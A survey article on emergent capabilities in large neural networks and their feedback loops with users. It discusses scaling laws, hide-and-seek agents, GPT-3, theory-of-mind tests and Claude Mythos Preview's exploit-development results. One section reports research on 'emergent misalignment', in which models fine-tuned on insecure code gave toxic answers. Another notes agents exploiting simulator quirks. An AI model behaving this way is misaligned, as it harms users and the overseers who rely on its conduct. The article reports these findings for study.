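# Emergent Capabilities in Large Neural Networks and Their Feedback Loops with Human Behaviour

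## What is meant by emergence, capability and feedback

A neural network is a computer program that learns from data how to do tasks such as translating a sentence or answering a question, instead of following rules written by a person. Developers write a learning procedure, run it on a very large body of material, and test the result to find out what it can do. Tests of large networks have revealed abilities that the developers neither trained for nor expected. Researchers often call these "emergent capabilities", but disagree about how suddenly they appear, what causes them, and whether "emergent" is the right word.

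People who use a network may come to write, choose and search differently, and developers can train later networks on records of that behaviour. The result is a feedback loop, in which networks and their users partly shape each other.

### Training, loss and scale

Most of the debate about emergence concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities from the text and from its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of parameters. They are random at the start of training, so the model's first predictions are useless.

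Training repeats a short cycle. The procedure runs the model on a passage and compares its prediction with the token that came next. It then computes an error, called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 per cent, and 2.3 if it was 10 per cent. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and the procedure adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions. The model's pretraining loss is its average loss over a large body of text, and lower is better.

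Nothing in the training cycle refers to any particular fact or skill. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that trained models have learned that apples grow on trees, though no programmer entered that fact. Developers now add later stages in which they train the model on examples of good answers or reward it for outputs that score well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) treats the "reasoning models" produced by this reward training as a separate class.

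Scale means the size of a training run, which researchers measure by the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. When they plot pretraining loss against scale, the points fall close to a smooth curve, and a formula fitted to that curve is a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + a·C⁻ᵇ

where C is computation, L₀ is a floor that no amount of computation removes (text is never fully predictable), and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about 11 per cent. A developer can therefore estimate the loss of an expensive run before paying for it. The law is an observed regularity, and its explanation is still a research topic: Berti and colleagues mention recent work that traces it to the way networks store many features in overlapping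 form.

Scores on single tasks improve less smoothly than the loss. CSET gives the example of three-digit addition, at which language models did poorly until they reached a certain scale, when their scores suddenly jumped. The loss can still fall smoothly because it is an average over all tokens. If sums make up one token in a million, a model can go from always getting them wrong to always getting them right while the average falls by only a few millionths.

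The metric, the rule that turns outputs into a score, can also steepen a curve. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the other digits, and the test gives credit only if all three digits are right. The score is then p³. As p rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from under 1 per cent to 12.5 per cent to 73 per cent. The curve bends more sharply with ten digits, where the model gets about one answer in a thousand right at p = 0.5 and about one in three at p = 0.9.

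A capability is something a model can do at a stated level of success on a stated kind of task. A claim that a model can add, for example, should specify how many digits the numbers have and how often the model gets the answer right. Results also depend on how the test is worded. CSET notes that asking a model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematical tasks with no further training, so a poor result may reflect the question more than the model. Although a test can show that a model has a capability, a failed test is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

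### The word before machine learning

"Emergent" became a technical term in 1875, in a treatise by the English philosopher George Henry Lewes. (Some accounts, including Berti and colleagues', give 1877.) In *Resultants and Emergents*, Lewes wrote that a resultant is a sum or difference of its causes, which anyone can trace in it. Adding heat to heat, for example, simply gives more heat. An emergent comes from causes of different kinds and does not show how they worked together. His example was water, which resembles neither oxygen nor hydrogen. But he thought a mathematical formula might one day express how the two gases become water, and wrote that "till then we must regard the water as an emergent". Lewes's label therefore depended partly on the limits of human knowledge, and a discovery could make it no longer apply.

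The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan later built a theory of evolution on the word and gave it a stronger meaning. Morgan (1921) wrote in *Emergence* that when carbon combines with sulphur, a chemist can predict the compound's weight but has to see the compound once to learn some of its other properties. He thought that life, if truly emergent, likewise could not have been predicted from even the fullest possible knowledge of physics and chemistry. But he already treated unpredictability and suddenness as separate ideas. An emergent step might look like a leap, he thought, but it leaves no gap in the course of events and is better described as a change of direction.

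Machine-learning researchers mostly trace their use of "emergence" to *More Is Different*, an article by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the fundamental laws but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He was arguing against the belief that whoever knows the laws knows, in principle, everything worth knowing. Physicists, for example, had every law they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before they explained it.

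Anderson also used a series of molecules to show how gradual changes can add up to a difference in kind, so that the two ends of the series need different descriptions. Ammonia is a small pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate. For a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms, it no longer makes sense to expect a flip. It therefore has a lasting left- or right-handedness, which ammonia lacks.

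The physicist Ross McKenzie notes that the word "emergence" does not occur in Anderson's article. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, dates Anderson's first printed use of the term to 1981. In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) applied the phrase "emergent property" to his earlier argument. The physicist John Hopfield had already brought the idea to neural networks in a 1982 paper on memory as a collective property of many simple units. CSET credits Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with later defining emergence as qualitative change that arises from quantitative increases in scale. Steinhardt named Anderson's article as the inspiration for this definition.

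### Unplanned, abrupt, unforecast

In machine learning the word now carries at least three meanings, and writers slide between them.

An ability is emergent in the sense of being unplanned if the developers did not train for it directly. Emergence in this sense is normal in neural networks, because people design only the structure and the learning procedure and discover the rest by testing. Berti and colleagues find a version of this usage in the media, where "emergent" can cover anything a model picks up while learning to predict text.

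An ability is abrupt if measured performance stays near chance and then rises steeply as model size, data or training time increases. It is unforecast if nobody predicted it from smaller models or earlier stages of training. Wei and colleagues combined these two properties in the most-cited definition, proposed in 2022, under which an ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

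"Unplanned" describes what the developers did, "abrupt" describes the shape of a curve under a given metric, and "unforecast" describes what somebody knew. Hypothetical cases show that each property can occur without the other two.

Suppose a laboratory trains five models of increasing size on general web text. Nobody has collected material on knitting, but the models can sometimes rewrite a knitting pattern for a different garment size. The first four succeed on 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of patterns. From this trend, the laboratory correctly predicts that the fifth will succeed on 60 per cent. The ability is unplanned, but it develops gradually and predictably as model size increases.

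Suppose a developer wants a model that can do ten-digit sums and fills the training data with worked examples. Small models get almost no complete answers right. The developer tracks the share of single digits they get right, extends that trend, and calculates the model size at which the score for complete answers will rise sharply. Larger models then show that rise. The ability appears abruptly, even though the developer intended and predicted it.

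Finally, a company trains models to summarise patients' notes, using data gathered for that purpose. Doctors accept 40, 42 and 44 per cent of the summaries from the three smallest models, so the company expects 46, 48 and 50 per cent from the next three. The actual figures are 48, 53 and 59. The company's forecast was wrong even though it had trained the models for this skill, their performance was never near chance, and the acceptance rate rose without a sudden jump.

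An ability can also go unforecast because nobody tried to predict it. CSET remarks that people cannot predict capabilities they never thought to measure. Showing that an ability was unpredictable takes more than this kind of surprise; it requires evidence that competent attempts to predict it fail.

McKenzie defines emergence by yet another property, novelty, which means that the whole has a property its parts lack. He lists discontinuity and unpredictability as separate characteristics and says that nobody has established whether either is necessary or sufficient for novelty. Berti and colleagues agree with complexity scientists who would use the word only when a new, simpler description of the network's internal workings explains its behaviour. Because "emergent" has so many meanings, "unplanned", "abrupt" or "unforecast" is safer wherever one of them fits.

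### Feedback, from thermostats to language models

In a feedback loop, the effects of a process influence the process itself. A thermostat, the standard example, measures the temperature of a room and compares it with a set point, say 20 degrees. If the room is too cold, the thermostat turns the heating on, and when the room has warmed enough, it turns the heating off. This is a damping loop, which engineers call "negative feedback", because the response opposes the change that caused it. In an amplifying loop, or "positive feedback", the response adds to the change. When someone holds a microphone too near its loudspeaker, the microphone picks up the amplified sound, the loudspeaker plays it louder, and the sound builds to a howl within a second.

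A little arithmetic covers both. Let x be the distance from the starting balance and g the fraction of that distance that the loop adds in each round, so that

xₙ₊₁ = (1 + g)·xₙ

With g = −0.5, a disturbance of 4 shrinks to 2, then 1, then 0.5. With g = +0.5, it grows to 6, 9 and 13.5. Correction can also be too strong. With g = −2.5, each response opposes the last deviation but overshoots, so the disturbance swings from 4 to −6 to 9 and keeps growing. Real loops seldom keep a constant g, and amplification stops when it reaches a limit, such as the power of the loudspeaker. Anyone who knows g and the starting point can still calculate how an amplifying loop will grow, so amplification alone does not make a loop unpredictable.

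Software that learns from its own effects can produce loops of this kind. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. Each day the program sent officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers found crimes there partly because they were present, and their reports went back into the program, which sent officers to the same districts again. In the long run, the simulated distribution of crime was unrealistic compared with historical records. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that makes a district less likely to receive officers as the crimes discovered there enter the data. Pedreschi and colleagues suggest that small changes to such a program can make a real difference to the whole system. Because the evidence comes from a simulation, it shows that the mechanism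 can work this way but not how strongly it operates in any actual city.

The loop between people and a language model has four steps. An invented email assistant can illustrate them:

1. The model produces an output. It proposes "Happy to discuss" as the closing line of a message.
2. People respond. Many writers keep the line, including some who would have written something else.
3. Someone records the response. The company that runs the assistant stores which proposals writers kept and which they deleted.
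4. Developers retrain. They use the records as text to imitate or as a reward to pursue, and the next version proposes the line more often.

In this example, the loop amplifies use of the phrase. If writers instead grew tired of the phrase and deleted it, the same four steps would dampen its use, because the records would make the next version less likely to produce it. Whether the loop amplifies or dampens depends on how people respond, which can change from one round to the next. Without the fourth step, the program still influences its users, but the loop is incomplete.

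Researchers rarely observe all four steps. Pedreschi and colleagues, who mainly study the recommendation systems of online platforms, complain that the available data typically show what users chose but not what the system had recommended, and that outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain. Much of the evidence therefore covers one part of the loop, and researchers infer the rest.

Two disputes follow. One is whether new abilities are really abrupt and unpredictable, or whether better measurements on smaller models would have made them predictable. This matters in practice because if a model suddenly became able to find and exploit serious software flaws, people would have little time to prepare.

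The other dispute is whether feedback loops involving people prevent prediction in a way that industrial ones do not. Pedreschi and colleagues hold that the human-AI loop differs from earlier interactions between people and machines, including in its speed and the number of interactions. Chemical plants are also full of feedback, and engineers run them by calculation. But people, unlike the chemicals in a reactor, may change how they respond because of what the system did earlier. It is still unsettled whether those changes are regular enough to measure and include in the equations.

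## Abilities and behaviours that developers did not plan

Whether an ability was unplanned depends on how the model was trained, which outsiders can check when developers publish what they rewarded or which examples they used. This information is public for the agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek, the 2020 language model GPT-3, and a set of models that researchers retrained on insecure computer code. Much less is public about the training of the models that passed psychologists' false-belief tests, or of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In both cases, some people suspect that the developers did train for the ability.

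### Tool use in a game of hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained software agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers on a floor with randomly placed walls, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. An agent could move, grab an object, or lock an object so that the other team could not move it. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

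The agents learned by reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to reward. After the preparation time, the hiders received a reward of 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other term was a penalty for straying too far from the play area, so the agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp. They nevertheless went through six strategies:

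1. Running and chasing. At first the hiders simply ran away and the seekers followed.
2. Fort building. After about 25 million games, the hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make a shelter.
3. Ramp use. After another 75 million games, the seekers moved ramps up to the shelter and jumped in.
4. Ramp defence. Some 10 million games later, the hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
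5. Box surfing. After 380 million games in all, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
6. Surf defence. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

Each strategy changed the problem that the other team had to solve, and this pressure led the agents to use tools without being directly rewarded for it. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last strategy and write that the two later ones surprised them. Box surfing appeared roughly 270 million games after ramp defence. A researcher who stopped the experiment halfway through those games could reasonably have concluded that the agents had no new strategies left to find.

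The team noticed the changes by watching games and recording how far the agents moved objects and how many they locked. Reward was a poor guide, since the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. The records show clear shifts in behaviour but do not measure how often an agent succeeded at a given strategy, so they only weakly support the claim that each strategy appeared abruptly.

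Box surfing also depended on a quirk of the simulation that let an agent propel itself while standing on a box it was holding. Baker and colleagues list this among the inaccuracies their agents were good at exploiting. Fewer strategies appeared when the team varied the world less from game to game, and training never reached ramp defence when they used much smaller batches of experience for each update.

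The agents that Baker and colleagues trained on hide-and-seek did not acquire a general skill with tools. The researchers gave them five further tasks in the same simulated world, such as building a shelter around an object or remembering how many boxes had moved behind a wall. Prior training on hide-and-seek gave only slightly better results than two comparison methods on three of the five tasks.

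### GPT-3 and learning from examples in the prompt

The hide-and-seek agents needed millions of further games to acquire each new strategy. A large language model, however, can perform some new tasks without further training if its prompt, the text a user gives it, contains a few worked examples. For example, if a prompt lists several English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with one more English word, the model may continue with the correct French word even though its parameters have not changed.

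In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether GPT-3 could do tasks from instructions or examples in its prompt, which they call in-context learning. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next token of text, and it had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. The team gave it only an instruction ("zero-shot"), one example ("one-shot"), or as many examples as fitted into the prompt, usually 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy was 64.3 per cent zero-shot, 68.0 per cent one-shot and 71.2 per cent few-shot. The few-shot result equalled or beat the best results from models trained specially for the test that also had to answer without looking anything up.

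GPT-3 could also unscramble words, use an invented word after a single definition, and do three-digit arithmetic. It did poorly on some other tasks, including a test of whether one statement follows from another.

Brown and colleagues suggest how next-token prediction could produce the ability to perform a task from examples in the prompt. Ordinary text sometimes repeats a small task several times in a row, as a vocabulary list does. A model that picks up the pattern from the first lines will predict the later ones better, so training favours parameters that make this possible. The team leaves open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one that appeared in its training data.

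In-context learning was unplanned in the sense that OpenAI did not train directly for it, but the company hoped for it and built a larger model, GPT-3, to get it. GPT-2, the previous model in the series, had already shown a weak version, with 4 per cent accuracy on one set of questions. Brown and colleagues noted that loss falls smoothly with scale and that many abilities improve as loss falls. They inferred that in-context learning might also improve strongly with scale, and trained GPT-3 to test that hypothesis.

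Other researchers were more surprised. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford computer scientist, later spoke to Quanta Magazine about a wider range of abilities, including naming a film from a row of emojis. He said he knew of no literature that had discussed whether language models could do such things. These reactions are compatible with OpenAI's forecast, because the company predicted a general improvement without listing the tasks that would improve.

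Brown and colleagues trained a series of smaller models, starting at 125 million parameters, and found that scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. Three-digit addition was one exception, and whether such exceptions are real jumps is a separate question about measurement. Examples in the prompt often helped large models more than small ones.

### Insecure code and answers about other things

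Training can change how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do, and the changes in behaviour may extend well beyond the training examples. Betley and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and named it "emergent misalignment".

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned aligned models, which developers had already trained to behave acceptably towards users. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In each of these examples, an assistant supplied computer code that contained a security flaw. The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

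Betley and colleagues ran two comparisons that narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the broader change, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce it. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that was framed as educational did not show it either, so exposure to flawed code is also not enough. The remaining difference is what the examples imply about the assistant. Supplying flawed code for a lesson is helpful, while slipping it into ordinary work is careless or malicious. A natural reading is that training strengthened a general tendency towards bad conduct, of which writing insecure code was one instance. The comparisons are consistent with that reading but do not show what changed inside the models.

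This is an unusually clear case of unplanned behaviour, because the researchers chose the fine-tuning examples themselves and none of them dealt with the unrelated questions. The effect spread further than expected, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* places the finding in a line of research on unexpected behaviour. Comparing a model only before and after fine-tuning cannot show whether it changed gradually or suddenly. To find out, researchers would have to ask the model the same questions at many stages of fine-tuning.

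Fine-tuning made vicious answers more likely in ordinary use. It did not add a capability, because a model that can write dialogue for a villain can already produce such answers. A developer who tests only what a model can do might therefore see no difference.

### False-belief tests

Researchers disagree about whether large neural networks have theory of mind, the capacity to work out what others believe and want. Nobody doubted, by contrast, that the agents in the hide-and-seek experiment had moved the ramps.

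Psychologists test children for theory of mind with false-belief tasks. In one type, a child learns that a container holds something other than its label suggests and has to say what a newcomer will think is inside. In the other, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, someone else moves it, and the child has to say where the character will look. To answer correctly, the child must distinguish the other person's belief from the facts.

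Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave language models written theory-of-mind tasks. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), he reported that models from before 2020 solved almost none of the 40 tasks. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent, similar to children of three and a half, and a version from January 2022 solved 70 per cent, similar to six-year-olds. According to Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*, GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, solved about 90 per cent. Kosinski argued that either the models had theory of mind or the standard tests do not measure it.

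Ullman (2023) disputed the result in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* by changing small details of the stories. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate", and she cannot see inside. When completing a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent. When Ullman changed the bag to transparent plastic, the model still gave "chocolate" 95 per cent. It gave 98 per cent when Sam could not read, 97 per cent when she believed a friend who had told her that the bag held popcorn, and 87 per cent when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

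The other type of task produced similar errors. In Kosinski's version, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Ullman asked where Mark, who had moved the cat, would think it was. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99 per cent probability to the basket.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. He compared the model to a machine that answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average would be over 99 per cent, but the single failure suggests that it memorised answers and never learned to multiply. He also rejected Kosinski's choice between accepting that the models have theory of mind and giving up the tests. He thought the tests could be valid for people and still prove little about a machine, because we may consider how each probably arrives at its answers.

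His own results show how sensitive the method is to wording, as the model sometimes favoured the right answer under one wording and the wrong one under another. An earlier version of his paper reported one failure too many, because a double space in the prompt had flipped the model's answer. With a single space, the model gave the right answer, "popcorn", a probability of 58 per cent when the story about the transparent bag ended with a sentence about what Sam loves eating.

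Kosinski's published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used a stricter rule, under which a model had to get all eight scenarios in a task right. One scenario involved a false belief, three were closely matched but the character's belief was true, and the other four were reversed versions of these. Older models solved no tasks, two models of the GPT-3.5 generation solved 20 per cent, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, again similar to the performance of six-year-olds.

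As with the three-digit sums, all-or-nothing scoring makes the rise steeper. If a model has a chance p of getting each scenario right, independently of the others, its score is p⁸. Scores of 20 and 75 per cent then correspond to p of about 0.82 and 0.96, so a gain of 14 percentage points on single scenarios would appear as a gain of 55 points on whole tasks. The stricter rule also shows how much the earlier score had depended on the lack of controls, since a model that was right nine times in ten on every kind of scenario would still solve 43 per cent of tasks.

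In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people at identifying false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly at detecting faux pas, which the team attributed to excessive caution about committing to a conclusion. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) review the objection that many of these published tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. They also describe a study in which Chen and colleagues wrote new tests from scratch. GPT-4 scored well above chance on them but about 10 percentage points below people.

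Models may also have failed Ullman's tests for a more mundane reason. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the story about the transparent container step by step to find where models went wrong. They concluded that the models often missed the commonsense inference that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that many of the errors disappear when the story states this explicitly. On this account, the models could represent beliefs but knew too little about transparent objects. The explanation fits the story about Mark less well, because he knows where he put the cat without having to see into a transparent container.

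In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter replying to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that newer models improved so suddenly that developers probably trained or engineered them to solve such tasks. If so, the ability was planned. They offer no direct evidence of this training, but suggest that a model that has practised the standard stories should infer a false belief wherever the pattern looks familiar, even if the container is transparent. GPT-3.5 had made this error in Ullman's experiment, but a model that lacks common sense about transparent objects would make it too, so the error does not show which explanation is right. Pang and colleagues also propose writing tasks whose whole structure differs from anything in the published literature. This would be a better test of whether models can go beyond familiar patterns, but it would not reveal what OpenAI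 had trained its models on.

### The cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview raises the same question about hidden training, with more at stake. Anthropic announced this general-purpose model on 7 April 2026 but at first released it only to selected companies and open-source developers, because it was so good at breaking into software. Attackers need to be able to discover vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in a program, and to develop exploits, which use known weaknesses to make the program do something its owner has not authorised.

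Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's own tests in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the team repeated the experiment. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

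Carlini and colleagues also had the new model search for unreported vulnerabilities, so that it could not recall them from its training data. It found one that had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say these improvements also made the model better at repairing software.

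The apparent size of a jump in ability depends on how it is measured. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The rate of complete attacks therefore rose from zero to 30 per cent, but the average number of steps completed rose from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22, which looks like a large but ordinary improvement. The institute cautions that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result may not carry over to well-defended systems.

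Later benchmarks showed a wide gap between Mythos Preview and other models in exploit development. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, report that Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of 41 test cases drawn from the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. No other model did so in any case under the same set-up. On a broader set of 898 vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times. But the first benchmark also gives credit for intermediate steps, and Opus 4.6 had already made some progress on those. Anthropic's team found an even less sudden rise in a test of how much simulated money a model can steal from cryptocurrency programs. The total had been doubling every 1.1 months among earlier models, and every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, which preceded Mythos Preview.

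*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single scale. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The interval excludes zero, so Mythos Preview did beat the trend, but the interval is wide, so the size of its lead is very uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

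Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering vulnerabilities harder to interpret. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so some of the increase may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The next model, Mythos 5, brought a smaller improvement. Anthropic's June 2026 system card placed it only modestly above Mythos Preview on exploit development.

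### Did Anthropic train for it?

A rival explanation is that Anthropic trained the model on cyberattacks with reinforcement learning, so that it practised breaking into programs and received a reward when it succeeded. This is conjecture from public information, but it is somewhat plausible. Such training would be easy to arrange, because a computer can check whether an attack worked far more easily than anyone can devise one, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Anthropic also already had suitable test environments, since it measures its models' cyber skills as a safety precaution.

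A larger pretraining run tends to improve a model modestly across many tasks, while reward training on a particular kind of task can improve it dramatically on that kind. Mythos Preview improved enormously at cyber tasks, substantially at software engineering, and generally less elsewhere.

That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic (2026) reports in the model's system card that scores rose sharply on many benchmarks, not just those for cyber tasks. General improvements can also produce a disproportionate gain in a skill that requires many steps in a row. If general training raises a model's success rate on each step of a ten-step exploit from 80 to 95 per cent, its success rate on the whole exploit rises from about 11 to 60 per cent. An uneven pattern would therefore also be expected if Anthropic's explanation is correct.

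Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved partway through development, from the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. The early copy was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill, and the April version was much stronger. A good part of the gain therefore came late in development, which counts against an explanation based only on the model's size. But late training could have consisted of general programming tasks, cyberattacks or both, so this evidence is not enough to establish whether Anthropic's account or its rival is correct.

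A developer could truthfully say that it had not "explicitly" trained a model to develop exploits even if it had rewarded the model for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, which uses many of the same skills. Whether the ability to develop exploits counts as unplanned would then depend on how narrowly one defines that ability.

Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing three kinds of information. The first is a list of the task types used in reward training, with the share that involved security and whether any task rewarded a working exploit. If none did, that would rule out direct training on attacks. If some did, their effect would still be uncertain. The second is the model's scores on the same exploit tests before and after each stage of training. A jump during a stage of general programming tasks would support Anthropic's account, and a jump during a stage of security tasks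 would support the rival account. The third, which would be the most convincing, is a controlled comparison of two copies of the same model, trained identically except that one received no security tasks. Betley and colleagues made this kind of comparison with secure and insecure code, though it would be expensive for a model of this size.

Without such disclosure, outsiders can judge how large and sudden the gain was but must rely on Anthropic's word that it was unplanned. The table lists a verdict for each case.

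| Case | What developers trained for | Unplanned? | Abrupt? | Unforecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use in hide-and-seek (2019) | Staying hidden, or keeping hiders in view | Yes | Partly: clear shifts in behaviour, but no measure of success at each strategy | Yes for box surfing and surf defence; no recorded forecast for the others |
| In-context learning in GPT-3 (2020) | Predicting the next token | Yes, though OpenAI hoped for it | Mostly not; some tasks, such as three-digit addition, are disputed | No for the general improvement; yes for many particular tasks |
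| Passing false-belief tests (2022–2024) | Predicting text, then giving answers that people prefer; full details not public | Disputed, as is the ability itself | Steep, but partly because of the scoring rule | No recorded forecast |
| Emergent misalignment (2025) | Writing insecure code | Yes | Unknown without tests during fine-tuning | Apparently yes |
| Exploit development by Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | General skills, according to Anthropic; full details not public | Yes according to Anthropic, but unverified | Yes for complete exploits; less so for partial progress | Partly: the upward trend was known, but the model was about 7 months ahead of it |

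## Are sudden jumps real, or made by the way performance is measured?

In several of the cases above, a model's progress looked sudden when the test counted only complete successes and more gradual when it gave partial credit. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of the jumps reported in language models can be explained this way. Some think certain abilities are missing below a given scale and appear once models pass it, while others think models improve steadily and the metric makes the improvement look sudden. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

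### Scores that stay at chance and then rise

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered published results from five families of language models and plotted each model's score against the computation used to train it. They looked for scores that stayed close to random guessing and then climbed well above it, and compared this change to a phase transition in physics, such as freezing.

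Three-digit addition is the best-known example of an apparently sudden jump. Berti and colleagues, citing measurements by Ganguli and colleagues, report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of these sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. The third score would have been hard to predict from the first two.

On other tasks, performance stays flat over a wider range of model sizes. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25 per cent right. In three model families, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

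In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With a single example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at its full size of 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, thought that its architecture or its next-token training might be to blame, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without that change.

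Wei and colleagues found that some techniques also help only above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only once models reached about 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved models with about 100 billion. The metric cannot easily explain this change from harm to benefit, because a harsh metric can hide a small gain but will not normally turn it into a loss. The change could still have been gradual.

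The threshold view allows an ability to appear at different sizes in different models. On 14 of the more than 200 tests in the BIG-Bench collection, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance. GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA had not, although they were more than twice as large. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may be the reason.

Wei and colleagues also considered whether the metric might be responsible for the jumps, and checked this on six BIG-Bench tasks. For each task they computed the loss on the correct answer, which falls whenever a model gives that answer a higher probability, even if the model still answers wrongly. On all six tasks, the loss improved among the small models while their ordinary scores were still near chance, so these models were making progress that the scores did not show. But the loss curves did not indicate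 the scale at which the scores would rise sharply, so Wei and colleagues continued to call all six abilities emergent.

They gave two reasons why a lack of partial credit is at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps. Many jumps occur on classification tests, where the answer is a single choice rather than a long string that must be completely right. And when a problem takes several steps, a lack of partial credit doesn't explain why the quality of those steps suddenly rises above chance.

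Some jumps disappeared when performance was measured with metrics that give partial credit, but others remained. According to Berti and colleagues, Wei's team used such metrics and still found sharp rises in performance on modified arithmetic, questions about chemical elements, transliteration from phonetic script, and translation between French and English.

### How a steady gain can look like a jump

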